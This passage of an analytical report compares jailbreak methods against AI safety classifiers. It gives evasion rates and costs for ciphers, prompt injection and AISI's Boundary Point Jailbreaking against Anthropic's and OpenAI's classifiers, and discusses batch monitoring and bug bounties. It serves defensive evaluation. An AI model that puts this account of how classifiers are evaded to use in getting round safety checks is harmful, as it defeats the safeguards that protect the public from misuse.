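| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| A prompt injection | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| One complex encoding | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most others | Near zero | Anything from very little to a great deal |

Disguising a request does not always trade capability for evasion. Jailbreaks that reduced the model's capability more did not consistently get past the classifier more often. Many ciphers made the model worse and still failed to evade the classifier.

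The complex encoding comes closest to the expected trade-off, but the attacker still keeps quite a lot of the model's capability. If the target never refuses, multiplying evasion by the remaining capability gives 0.35 to 0.61, depending on the model. The same calculation for Boundary Point Jailbreaking gives at least 0.87.

Most of the ciphers failed, perhaps because the classifier can read them, or perhaps because it blocks anything that looks like a code, as Anthropic had trained its first input classifier to do. Zhu and colleagues didn't test the classifier on harmless encoded prompts, so their results don't show which explanation is right. If it is the second, honest users who paste in encoded text would be blocked too. Anthropic also already had most of these jailbreaks from its own bounties and professional testers and may have trained the classifier on them, so a new cipher might do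 better.

Each model was tested on only 25 prompts, so a single prompt changes the evasion rate by 4 percentage points. A jailbreak that failed all 25 times could still have a true evasion rate of up to about 11%, and the 52% result is consistent with a true rate of roughly 31% to 72%. The evasion rate also includes exchanges in which the target model refused or misunderstood, which would inflate the rate more for a difficult encoding than for a readable prompt.

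The graph also plots evasion on harmful questions against capability on harmless ones, so it may understate how much capability the attacker loses.

### When the question stays readable

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, developed a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. It leaves the question readable and adds automatically discovered text that misleads the classifier. The trade-off hardly applies because the target model doesn't have to decipher the question.

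Zhu and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.07) between the classifier's score and the target model's loss of accuracy. This gives defenders little reason to expect that text which misleads the classifier more strongly will also distract the model more. The test used Sonnet 4.5, GPQA Diamond and 135 added texts, all from one run of the method. That sample is large enough to rule out a strong link, though only six of the texts fell in the group with the lowest classifier scores.

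The method hurt the model's performance much more when Zhu and colleagues tried it on long agent tasks. They blame their prompt setup, which interfered with the agent's instructions, and expect that a determined attacker could fix this.

AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports results against two companies' safeguards. AISI scored answers to harmful biology questions by whether they contained specific technical details.

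| Safeguard | Average score | Queries used | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | 25.5%, or 68% with better prompting | 660,000 | About $330 |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | 75.6% | 800,000 | About $210 |

Without the added text, the average score against Anthropic's classifiers was zero. The method attacks only the classifier, so AISI used a separate, human-written jailbreak to get past the target model's own refusals. AISI describes such jailbreaks as much easier to develop. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. A month earlier, Cunningham and colleagues had reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for the production version.

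The low price understates how hard the method is to develop and use. AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with AISI's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled people. AISI also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and it expects the companies would have shut down an ordinary account after repeated flags.

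AISI therefore recommends monitoring batches of queries instead of relying on a verdict about each exchange. A hypothetical example shows why this could work. Suppose the classifier flags half of an attacker's 660,000 queries and the company closes any account after 50 flags. The attacker would need 6,600 accounts. An honest user who sends 100 requests a day, with 0.05% of them wrongly flagged, would take nearly three years to reach 50 flags.

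Such monitoring is most useful while the attacker is still searching. Someone given a finished text may need only a few queries, so the company also has to recognise texts already in circulation or retrain the classifier against them.

AISI reported in February that both companies had built defences specific to its method, yet Zhu and colleagues still measured 92% to 100% evasion in May. Both findings can be true if the defences work across queries, because Zhu and colleagues evaluated each exchange separately. Their test measured how well the classifier resists a finished attack, not how hard it would be for an outsider to develop one unnoticed.

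Zhu and colleagues recommend that *safety cases*, the structured arguments companies use to justify releasing a model, not rely on jailbreaks making the model less capable. They say anyone claiming such a loss should measure it for the particular model, jailbreak and task. This seems right even if the other 27 jailbreaks on their graph had all greatly reduced capability, because the best attack was among those that reduced it least.

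### Other companies and outside testers

AISI has tested several developers' systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) is the closest thing to an independent comparison. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Experts needed 40 times longer to develop a biological-misuse jailbreak for one model than for another released six months earlier.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by a member of AISI's red team, reports that the time needed for a jailbreak rose from about 10 minutes to 7 hours. Protection also varied by subject: in one result, a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Strong protection in one subject is therefore weak evidence that the rest of a company's product is well protected.

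Davies found that general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. He credits improvements in resistance to investment in safeguards. This is what mismatched generalization would predict.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's figure isn't directly comparable with the 95% of attacks that Anthropic's classifiers blocked, because OpenAI's jailbreak tests cover the model without its production classifiers, and the two companies used different attacks on different subjects. The comparison between OpenAI's own models is also imperfect, because in the fixed tests described in OpenAI's system card, other models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, which lowers the older models' scores. Half of the prompts came from an attacking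 model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, so Astra's high scores can't all come from having seen the same attacker in training.

OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adjust their approach over several messages. The model gets credit only if it gives no harmful help across a set number of attempts, which reflects a real defender's position better than a per-attempt average does. Astra did better than its predecessors. Neither test isolates disguised requests from other kinds of jailbreak, so the size of OpenAI's gain against obfuscation is unknown.

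Some of OpenAI's other changes follow the direction AISI recommends. One safeguard combines warning signs from different conversations, and Astra can apply stricter limits to users OpenAI has flagged as high risk.

Bug bounties could supply better evidence about deployed systems, but OpenAI keeps most of it private. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get all five of its biology questions answered in a new chat without triggering moderation. Participants had to keep every prompt, answer and finding confidential. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announced in July that the programme would become permanent and the reward would double to $50,000. The announcement contains no results, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone had won or why OpenAI raised the reward.

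Some of this secrecy is justified, such as AISI withholding its attack texts and code, and Zhu and colleagues leaving out their full jailbreak templates. But secrecy also lets companies decide which results become public. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, whose staff wrote all three main papers on its classifiers, with a few outside co-authors on the first. They published a result that reflects badly on their own product, which makes the work more credible. Still, the work covers only one company's classifiers, mostly in one subject, and other developers' safeguards may fail in different places.

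Published evasion rates also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's bounty moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 within months, and companies usually try to block the jailbreaks they learn of, so the rates from May 2026 may no longer apply.
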